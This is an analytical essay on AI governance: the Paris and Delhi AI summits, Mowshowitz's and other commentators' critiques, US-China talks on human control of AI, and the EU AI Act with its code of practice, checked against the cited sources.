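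Mowshowitz was harsher on the United States. He wrote that its delegation had demanded that the serious risks be removed from the text and then refused to sign anyway, because of language associated with diversity programmes. For the claim about the demand, he relied on others, including a post by Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the United States had ordered that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. In his RUSI article, Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times for these demands.

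The published statement fits this account badly. The signatories cited United Nations resolutions and called for an international discussion on AI and the environment, so if the Americans made those demands, they failed on two of the three. Existential risk was already missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office. Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", so France had its own motive for leaving them out. American officials may have pressed for the omission in private, but the available evidence points at least as much to the hosts.

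The second part of the charge is more plausible. The Times article on Storyfa reports that the United States pushed to remove language about inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI, but the language stayed in. Academics quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* thought some people might see such phrases as the "ideological bias" that Vice President JD Vance warned against in his speech. But Ó hÉigeartaigh described this explanation for the refusal as widespread speculation.

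### Investment and Mistral

President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe. Mowshowitz asked what France cared about and answered, "Money, dear boy". Wildeford also thought fundraising was the summit's main result, but he could not tell how many years the French money would cover. He noted that America's largest cloud companies were spending $100 billion a year.

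Mowshowitz also accused Macron of endlessly promoting Mistral, the leading French AI company. He relied mainly on posts by people who had been in Paris, including the journalist Shakeel Hashim. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a fuller account in Hashim's newsletter, describes "endless promotions of Mistral and other French startups" and notes that Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral, had been France's digital minister. Hashim offered this connection as "one possible explanation" for the summit's agenda, but Mowshowitz treated the explanation as settled and said the French had been "completely regulatorily captured".

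A former minister's job at Mistral shows that the company had access to the government, but not who persuaded whom. A president who wanted a French rival to OpenAI would have promoted Mistral without any lobbying. The company's campaign over the EU's AI Act is better evidence of its influence than anything at the summit.

Wildeford noted that Mistral had promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but he could find no sign of one. He still welcomed the French investment because it would spread useful AI and give American companies a democratic competitor. Mowshowitz granted only that France's nuclear power made it a reasonable place for some data centres.

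### JD Vance's speech

Vance told the summit that his subject was opportunity and not safety, and remarked that safety had been in the conference's title two years earlier. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) shows that he made four main points:

- American AI should remain the world's best, and other countries should choose the United States as their partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
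- AI must stay free of ideological bias and must not become a tool of censorship.
- AI should create jobs and make workers more productive.

He also warned foreign governments that America would not accept "tightening the screws on US tech companies". People best remembered his statement that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

Mowshowitz called the speech suicidal and wrote that Vance opposed "any precautions whatsoever of any kind". The transcript does not support the latter claim. Mowshowitz quoted Vance's closing warning against holding back on AI but omitted the next sentence, in which Vance said this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters". Vance had also promised to protect American chips and models from theft and misuse, and to keep adversaries from acquiring AI that threatened Americans.

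The omitted sentence softens the speech but doesn't change its main point. Vance compared AI to the Marquis de Lafayette's sabre, which is dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones. Mowshowitz read the ending as a claim that AI is dangerous only if the wrong people get it first, and the comparison supports his reading. In the speech, Vance never discussed a system that escapes its builders' control.

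Mowshowitz also disagreed with Vance's claim that AI would "never replace human beings". He thought AI was probably still creating more jobs than it destroyed, but he considered "never" an article of faith and offered translators as a counterexample. Wildeford, who agreed with much of the speech, also found no evidence for Vance's claim.

Mowshowitz's sharpest factual dispute with Vance was over whether large companies want regulation. Vance said the people who demand it most aggressively are "very often" those who already dominate the market, and that governments should ask whether the rules those people want serve the public. Mowshowitz called this a lie and said the big technology companies opposed such rules even more fiercely in private than in public.

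Some public evidence supports Mowshowitz's view. Wildeford also saw these companies lobbying hard against regulation, and Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, praised Vance's speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" in a March 2025 post. The Chamber speaks for many kinds of business, so its praise is only weak evidence about the AI companies. Vance's suspicion can still be reasonable in a particular case, because a company may oppose most rules and support one that would hurt a smaller rival. But his claim was misleading about who was asking for AI safety laws. Mowshowitz named Anthropic and Elon Musk as the exceptions, called their support lukewarm at best, and said they hardly counted as Big Tech.

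### The closing window

Mowshowitz wrote that events had vindicated the strategy of getting regulation passed "before the window closes", and that it might already be too late, especially for federal law in the United States. If governments acted later, he expected them to act hastily after a crisis, without the necessary expertise or international ties.

He was answering people who, like Seb Krier around the time of Seoul, argued for waiting until researchers understood AI better. Waiting risks politicians losing interest in the meantime. Suppose an early, clumsy law is worth 1 and a later, better-informed law is worth 2. Waiting is then better only if the chance that politicians will still be willing to act is above one half. Paris was a good reason to lower one's estimate of that chance, because governments that had signed warnings about catastrophic harm in 2023 would not repeat them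 fifteen months later.

We cannot tell from one summit how far to lower it. Paris took place three weeks after a change of American president and soon after DeepSeek's success had alarmed Western governments. Opinion had changed quickly and could change back, and Wildeford expected the consensus of 2026 to be different again. Early action can also be undone, as President Biden's executive order was. Some of the hostility in Paris may even have been a reaction to the earlier push for rules, in which case pushing early helped to end the chance of getting them.

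Later events partly support the argument. States were still able to pass laws on frontier AI in 2025, when California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act. In *AI #157: Burn the Boats* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage that these laws helped a little but were "very watered down". Mowshowitz's pessimism about Washington has proved more accurate. In November 2026 Dario Amodei was still outlining what a law on the pace of frontier AI should contain.

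### Other verdicts on Paris

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to focus on keeping democracies in the lead, the risks of AI and the coming economic upheaval. Mowshowitz thought "missed opportunity" was far too kind, since governments in Paris were tearing down the basis for cooperation and growing more hostile to each other. Amodei's goal of keeping democracies in the lead also makes an agreement with China harder to reach, and Mowshowitz considered such an agreement essential.

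Other critics cared more about who owns AI. The scholar Kate Crawford saw a "rupture" between people who wanted more capital, energy and private infrastructure and a public-interest camp concerned with labour, sustainability, safety and oversight. *Statement from AI Now Co-EDs Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West* argued that the summit was meant to interrupt the industry's boosterism but that talk of an arms race threatened to drown out the public interest. AI Now, the research institute they lead, worries about a handful of companies controlling the infrastructure. Mowshowitz dismissed this camp and treated its themes as a distraction from the risk of extinction. The summit gave the camp little more than it gave him, since the signatories offered mostly observatories on energy and jobs.

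Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, welcomed the summit's shift away from AI safety. His *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025) argued that fears of extinction distract from more immediate dangers, such as amateurs making biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks. He regretted that Britain and America had not signed the summit's statement, because their signatures would have helped to end attention to the speculative risks. His best evidence was Britain's decision, just after the summit, to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and stress weapons, hacking and crime.

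The Paris statement does not support his hopes for a new focus on real dangers. Of the three dangers he named, the signatories mentioned only disinformation. A government that shared his priorities therefore had the same reason to be disappointed as one that shared Mowshowitz's.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the summit series could no longer do what Britain had intended. He advised against trying to steer India back towards the goals of Bletchley, because mixing extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would weaken the work on all of them. He wanted separate channels for security, limited to the most advanced models, and thought Washington would find these easier to accept.

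### The summit in New Delhi

India held the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, from 16 to 20 February 2026. Fathom's *The Biggest AI Summit Yet* reported more than 250,000 registered attendees, over 20 heads of state and 400 official sessions. Before the summit, Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the original vision of a safety summit had become diluted over time. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called the meeting a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

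The United Nations had a larger role in Delhi than in Paris, where the signatories had reaffirmed their plan for an international scientific panel. In Delhi, the UN secretary-general said that a UN panel would work towards "science-led governance", and the American delegation warned against centralised control (Forster, 2026).

Mowshowitz gave the summit one section of his weekly roundup, *AI #157*, and again relied heavily on other people's accounts. One summary he shared described the event as fine for a world in which AI never gets much better. It also reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman warned the participants that they were not ready and was ignored, and that China was shut out entirely. Mowshowitz also drew on the policy writer Dean Ball, who had travelled to Delhi hoping to discuss how powerful AI would affect developing economies and found that officials would not accept that such AI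 was coming.

This surprised even Mowshowitz, who was used to elites ignoring existential risk but had not fully realized how many of them also denied that AI was becoming more capable. He thought the best outcome would be for the whole world to stop superintelligence or manage it together. If that was impossible, he thought it might be better for most countries to keep ignoring AI's power. Governments that understood its power but not its danger would demand a share of it, and more competitors would make the race harder to stop. This argument is in some tension with his enthusiasm for the long list of signatures at Bletchley.

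### Talks about human control

Mowshowitz wrote in February 2025 that hopes for coordination on existential risk were "utterly collapsing". Later in the same post, he wrote that the world could change course "potentially in quite a hurry" as AI advanced and crises forced people to face it. The two statements together allow for almost any outcome, so they are more useful as a description of the moment and a guess about how long it would last. The first statement looked right for a year, but by late 2026 the second looked right instead.

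In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a joint dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no written statement from the talks that included this promise.

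These talks cover the subject that the Paris signatories left out, and they include the two countries whose cooperation Mowshowitz considered most important. So far, though, the only public results are general statements and a plan to keep talking. Because the talks took place outside the summit series, Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice to look for narrower channels has held up better than any hope of reviving Bletchley in its original form.

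Britain is trying a third route, through the G20. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, but most of its members also signed the Paris statement, which avoided the subject.

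The proposal may delay AI rules in Britain. During the Paris summit, Hashim reported that Kyle said Britain would regulate AI and force companies to hand over their models for testing. Mowshowitz included this pledge among the few bits of good news. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

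## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act is a law, unlike the declarations and promises made at the summits, which nobody could enforce. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine companies that break the Act's rules for large models. *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (Bommasani, Hau and colleagues, 2024) called it the first comprehensive legislation on AI. The Commission published a draft in April 2021, negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers companies anywhere in the world that sell AI in the EU.

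Most of the Act sorts AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and allows others only under conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) gives credit scoring and the evaluation of educational outcomes as examples of these "high-risk" uses. A separate part, missing from the Commission's first draft, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are the main example. Developers of the most capable models have further duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks such models pose.

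| Part of the Act | Main requirements | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nobody may sell or use AI for the listed purposes | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | Risk management, suitable data, technical records, human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement |
| All general-purpose models | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | August 2025 |
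| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The same, plus testing, reduction of risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025 |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Engineers commonly estimate this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens is just above the threshold. Its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

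Critics have said the threshold covers both too few models and too many. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, thought that only GPT-4, perhaps Google's Gemini and one or two other models crossed it, and that it would miss the smaller but increasingly powerful models developers were starting to build. Garicano, in *The Strange Kafka World of the EU AI Act*, complained that the threshold treats a model as a systemic risk even after months of safe use. Both complaints arise because the amount of computation is a poor measure of danger. Its advantage is that a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

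Companies can also plan around a published threshold. In *AI #42* (2023), Mowshowitz cited an estimate that Gemini Ultra had taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train, just below the 10^26 at which President Biden's executive order required a report. "Again, what a coincidence," he wrote. The estimate had wide error bars, so it is weak evidence that Google was avoiding the American threshold. The same estimate would have been nine times the European threshold of 10^25.

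### The fight over models

In late 2023 the negotiations stalled over whether to regulate general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models. According to Stanford CRFM (2023), the European Parliament wanted requirements, while the Commission and the Spanish presidency of the Council, where the member states sit, favoured two tiers of rules. France, Germany and Italy wanted "mandatory self-regulation". Fortune (2023) explained that under their plan, the stricter rules would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model it ran on.

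Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, argued for regulating only the uses of AI models. In a statement that Willison reproduced on his blog, Mensch compared a foundation model to the programming language C. Governments ban malware written in C but not C itself, and he saw nothing in the behaviour of language models that justified treating them differently.

Häggström (2023) quoted an English-language answer to this kind of argument in a Swedish blog post. The answer is very probably by Mowshowitz, since it uses "mundane utility", his usual phrase for AI's everyday benefits. The writer argues that if any competent user can use a model for a dangerous purpose, a government that doesn't regulate the model will have to regulate what people do with it, which would "force the policing of every computer". The writer was also happy to support measures against everyday harms.

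Which side is right depends on how much work a user must still do to cause harm with the model. The programming language C doesn't give a novice malware, so Mensch's comparison holds for a model that only helps people who are already skilled, but not for one that can plan and carry out an attack on request. A government can also watch a dozen developers much more easily than millions of users, especially after a developer has released the weights and cannot take them back. For credit scoring, it makes sense to regulate the lender instead, because the same model may be unfair when it decides on loans and harmless when it writes poetry.

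Mowshowitz was slower to judge the Act itself. In *AI #42*, published the week after the December deal, he wrote that press coverage had been "terrible at telling us what is in the bill". He had drafted a section on rumours about the law, including that it exempted open models and counted taking an average in Excel as AI, but he held it back until he could find out what the text said. He hoped somebody would spare him from reading the whole thing. Waiting was sensible, because the negotiators had announced an agreement without a final text. He also reassured himself that nothing would take effect for several years, but the bans applied within fourteen months and the duties for general-purpose models within twenty.

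In *AI #53* (February 2024), he accused Mistral of using French pressure to make the EU "cripple the regulations" and then immediately partnering with Microsoft, which had wanted the same result.

There is good evidence that Mistral had influence. Fortune reported that Cédric O, the co-founder and former minister, was leading its lobbying. VentureBeat's *The EU AI Act passed but Mistral parties on* judged that the lobbying had apparently succeeded, because the deal gave broad exemptions to open-source models. Germany also had a company to protect, Aleph Alpha, which SAP and Bosch had funded. But the three governments did not get self-regulation. Every developer of a general-purpose model has some binding duties, and the open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

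"Cripple" is therefore too strong for the rules on the largest models, which mattered most to Mowshowitz. It is fairer for the rules that cover everyone else, which the Verfassungsblog critic called "extremely weak". Mowshowitz's complaint about Microsoft also has some merit. European politicians had defended Mistral as a way to depend less on American technology, and within three months of the deal on the Act it had partnered with Microsoft.

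Mistral later became less hostile to the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in March that Mensch considered the law premature and too focused on technology but "in a workable state", and saw Europe's fragmented market as a larger problem. That July, Mensch still joined other European executives in asking for a two-year pause.

### Rules for everyday uses

Mowshowitz dislikes much European technology law. When Apple delayed its AI features in Europe and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, he called that law "deeply stupid" in *AI #70*. He described the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as harmful friction with almost no benefit, though its defenders would point to the right it gives people to see and erase the data companies hold about them. He was careful to distinguish these laws from the AI Act, noting that Apple had not mentioned the Act as a reason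 for the delay.

His clearest objection to the Act's approach to high-risk uses came in *AI #88* (2024), where he attacked a draft Texas bill for taking "an EU-style approach" to them. He expected the bill to do major damage to AI's benefits "while if anything making the important downsides worse". The downsides could get worse if legislators passed a long law on hiring software and then felt they had dealt with AI, or if the cost of such a law turned people against any further regulation.

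In *AI #132 Part 2* (2025) he reviewed an essay by Peter Goettler, head of the libertarian Cato Institute, and granted that its standard arguments against regulation are mostly correct in most contexts. He agreed, for instance, that regulation typically favours big companies, but thought people applied this point bizarrely to AI. So he is much more willing to support rules for frontier models than rules for everyday uses.

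The AI Act imposes duties on models with systemic risk and on high-risk systems, and the argument about big companies applies differently to each. Only a well-funded developer can train a model above 10^25 FLOP, so small companies escape the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates their models. The high-risk duties can fall on a start-up, as in Garicano's example of a small company building an AI tutor, which would need impact assessments, certificates, a risk management system and audits. A tutor can count as high-risk because the Act's list includes systems that evaluate what students have learned, even when the result is only used to choose the next lesson.

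Mowshowitz also sees large benefits in education. In *AI #42* he wrote that AI had "supercharged" learning for students who wanted to learn, and that tools which criticise a student's writing were purely good. The EU AI Act Newsletter relayed a warning that academics who use ChatGPT to assess students' work might break the law, because large language models may not meet the Act's requirements on transparency and training data. Those requirements might help a student who fails a course because of a chatbot's error, so Mowshowitz's objection is weaker where AI output decides a person's grade than where it only gives advice.

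Garicano wants the EU to repeal the Act. He counts at least 50 authorities that would enforce it and says an AI bank teller would need two humans to monitor it. The bank teller claim goes further than the Act's general rule, since the Act requires two people only to confirm an identification by a remote biometric system. A later article on the same site, Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, expresses doubt that every small regional authority can find staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. It attributes the lack of reform to the EU's structure. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its national income, so it has few ways to govern except through rules.

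City Journal's *Europe Blunders on AI* comes closest to Mowshowitz's view. It argues that the Act concentrates on bias and does surprisingly little about catastrophic risk. It also objects that the high-risk category puts résumé filters alongside medical devices that could kill someone. This criticism fits the high-risk list better than the Act as a whole, which also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

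Defenders reply that critics rarely explain how the Act prevents innovation. *The EU AI Act*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises readers to ask them, and suggests the law could be a good template for the United States as it tries to avoid a patchwork of rules. The high-risk duties have never applied, so every figure for their cost is a forecast. Critics can answer that founders consider upcoming laws when deciding where to start a company. But Europe was behind America in AI before the Commission drafted the Act, so the gap alone is weak evidence that the Act prevents innovation.

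Mowshowitz did defend one European proposal, the AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims to sue. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault caused the harm. During the Paris summit in February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of the member states and Parliament agreeing on it. Mowshowitz objected in his post on the summit.

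His objection fits his dislike of rules for each use, because courts can apply liability without a regulator first listing every dangerous application. He was also less afraid of lawsuits than industry groups were. In *AI #42* he discussed an American bill to remove a legal shield from AI companies, and the R Street Institute's warning that even the maker of a grammar checker could be liable for a fraudulent tax return. He answered that people can already sue over almost anything, but that doesn't mean they will win. Liability is of limited use against his larger concern, because no court can compensate anyone after a catastrophe that kills the victims and bankrupts the company.

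### The code of practice

The Act requires developers of the largest models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify how. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that this left companies unsure whether they were complying and regulators unsure what to enforce. The Act therefore called for a code of practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to meet the duties for general-purpose models. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, which took nearly a year and involved companies, academics and campaign groups. The EU published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the planned release date given in *Europe's New AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025).

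The code has three chapters:

- **Transparency.** Developers complete a standard form describing the model, keep it up to date, and give the relevant parts to regulators and to companies that build on the model.
- **Copyright.** They respect websites' machine-readable requests not to copy their content, take steps against outputs that infringe copyright, and appoint a contact for complaints.
- **Safety and security.** Developers of models with systemic risk write a safety framework, test each model against it, and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also report serious incidents.

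Companies use the code to comply with the law, and its safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Five months earlier, the EU had signed the Paris statement, which mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control.

Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act. A company that refuses has the same legal duties, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) stressed, but must show compliance another way. ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reported that a company that refuses might also face more scrutiny. The code is therefore less voluntary than the Seoul promises, which had no legal backing.

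Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Mowshowitz distinguishes between the chapters in a similar way, although xAI had an obvious commercial interest in avoiding the copyright chapter.

Meta refused to sign the code. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quoted its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Taken literally, the complaint is weak, because a voluntary code cannot add to a company's legal duties. It is stronger if the AI Office comes to treat the code as the normal standard, because a company that chose another method would then have to explain every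 difference. Releasing its models openly doesn't excuse Meta from the Act's duties on systemic risk, because by its own account it used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold.

The safety chapter partly addresses Mowshowitz's objections to the promises companies made at Seoul. Companies still define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, but they have to justify their choices to a regulator that can question them. The chapter also requires companies to protect model weights from insiders as well as outside thieves. He had reason to welcome that requirement. In *AI #70* he summed up a report by the research organisation RAND on 38 ways to steal a model's weights by saying that "right now they would all work".

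The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, which leaves a gap in the area he worries about most. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory may fall outside the law. Signatories to the code are expected to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but the AI Office would find this harder to enforce against a company that had released nothing.

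Chatham House thought the code would be valuable for global governance despite the disputes over its drafting. Companies that have written one set of safety procedures for Europe have little reason to write a weaker set for other places, and other governments can reuse the text.

### The law in late 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. At least one round of negotiations broke down before Parliament and the member states agreed. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, some to 2 December 2027 and the rest to 2 August 2028. It also bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, from December 2026.

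The amended law is no easier to read than the original, which Mowshowitz put off reading in 2023. In *AI Act as amended by Omnibus (Recast, original and redline)*, a blogger who signs as Michael combined the Act and the Omnibus amendments himself, because the EU takes "ages, if ever" to do so.

The Omnibus delayed the part of the Act that most resembles what Mowshowitz condemned in Texas, but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

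It is hard to tell whether these rules have changed what companies disclose. Under the code, companies send detailed reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The EU rules are also not the only reason companies now publish safety frameworks, since many had promised to do so at Seoul and California has since made it compulsory for large developers. The public summary of training data that the EU requires is a better test, because neither the Seoul commitments nor the California law required one.
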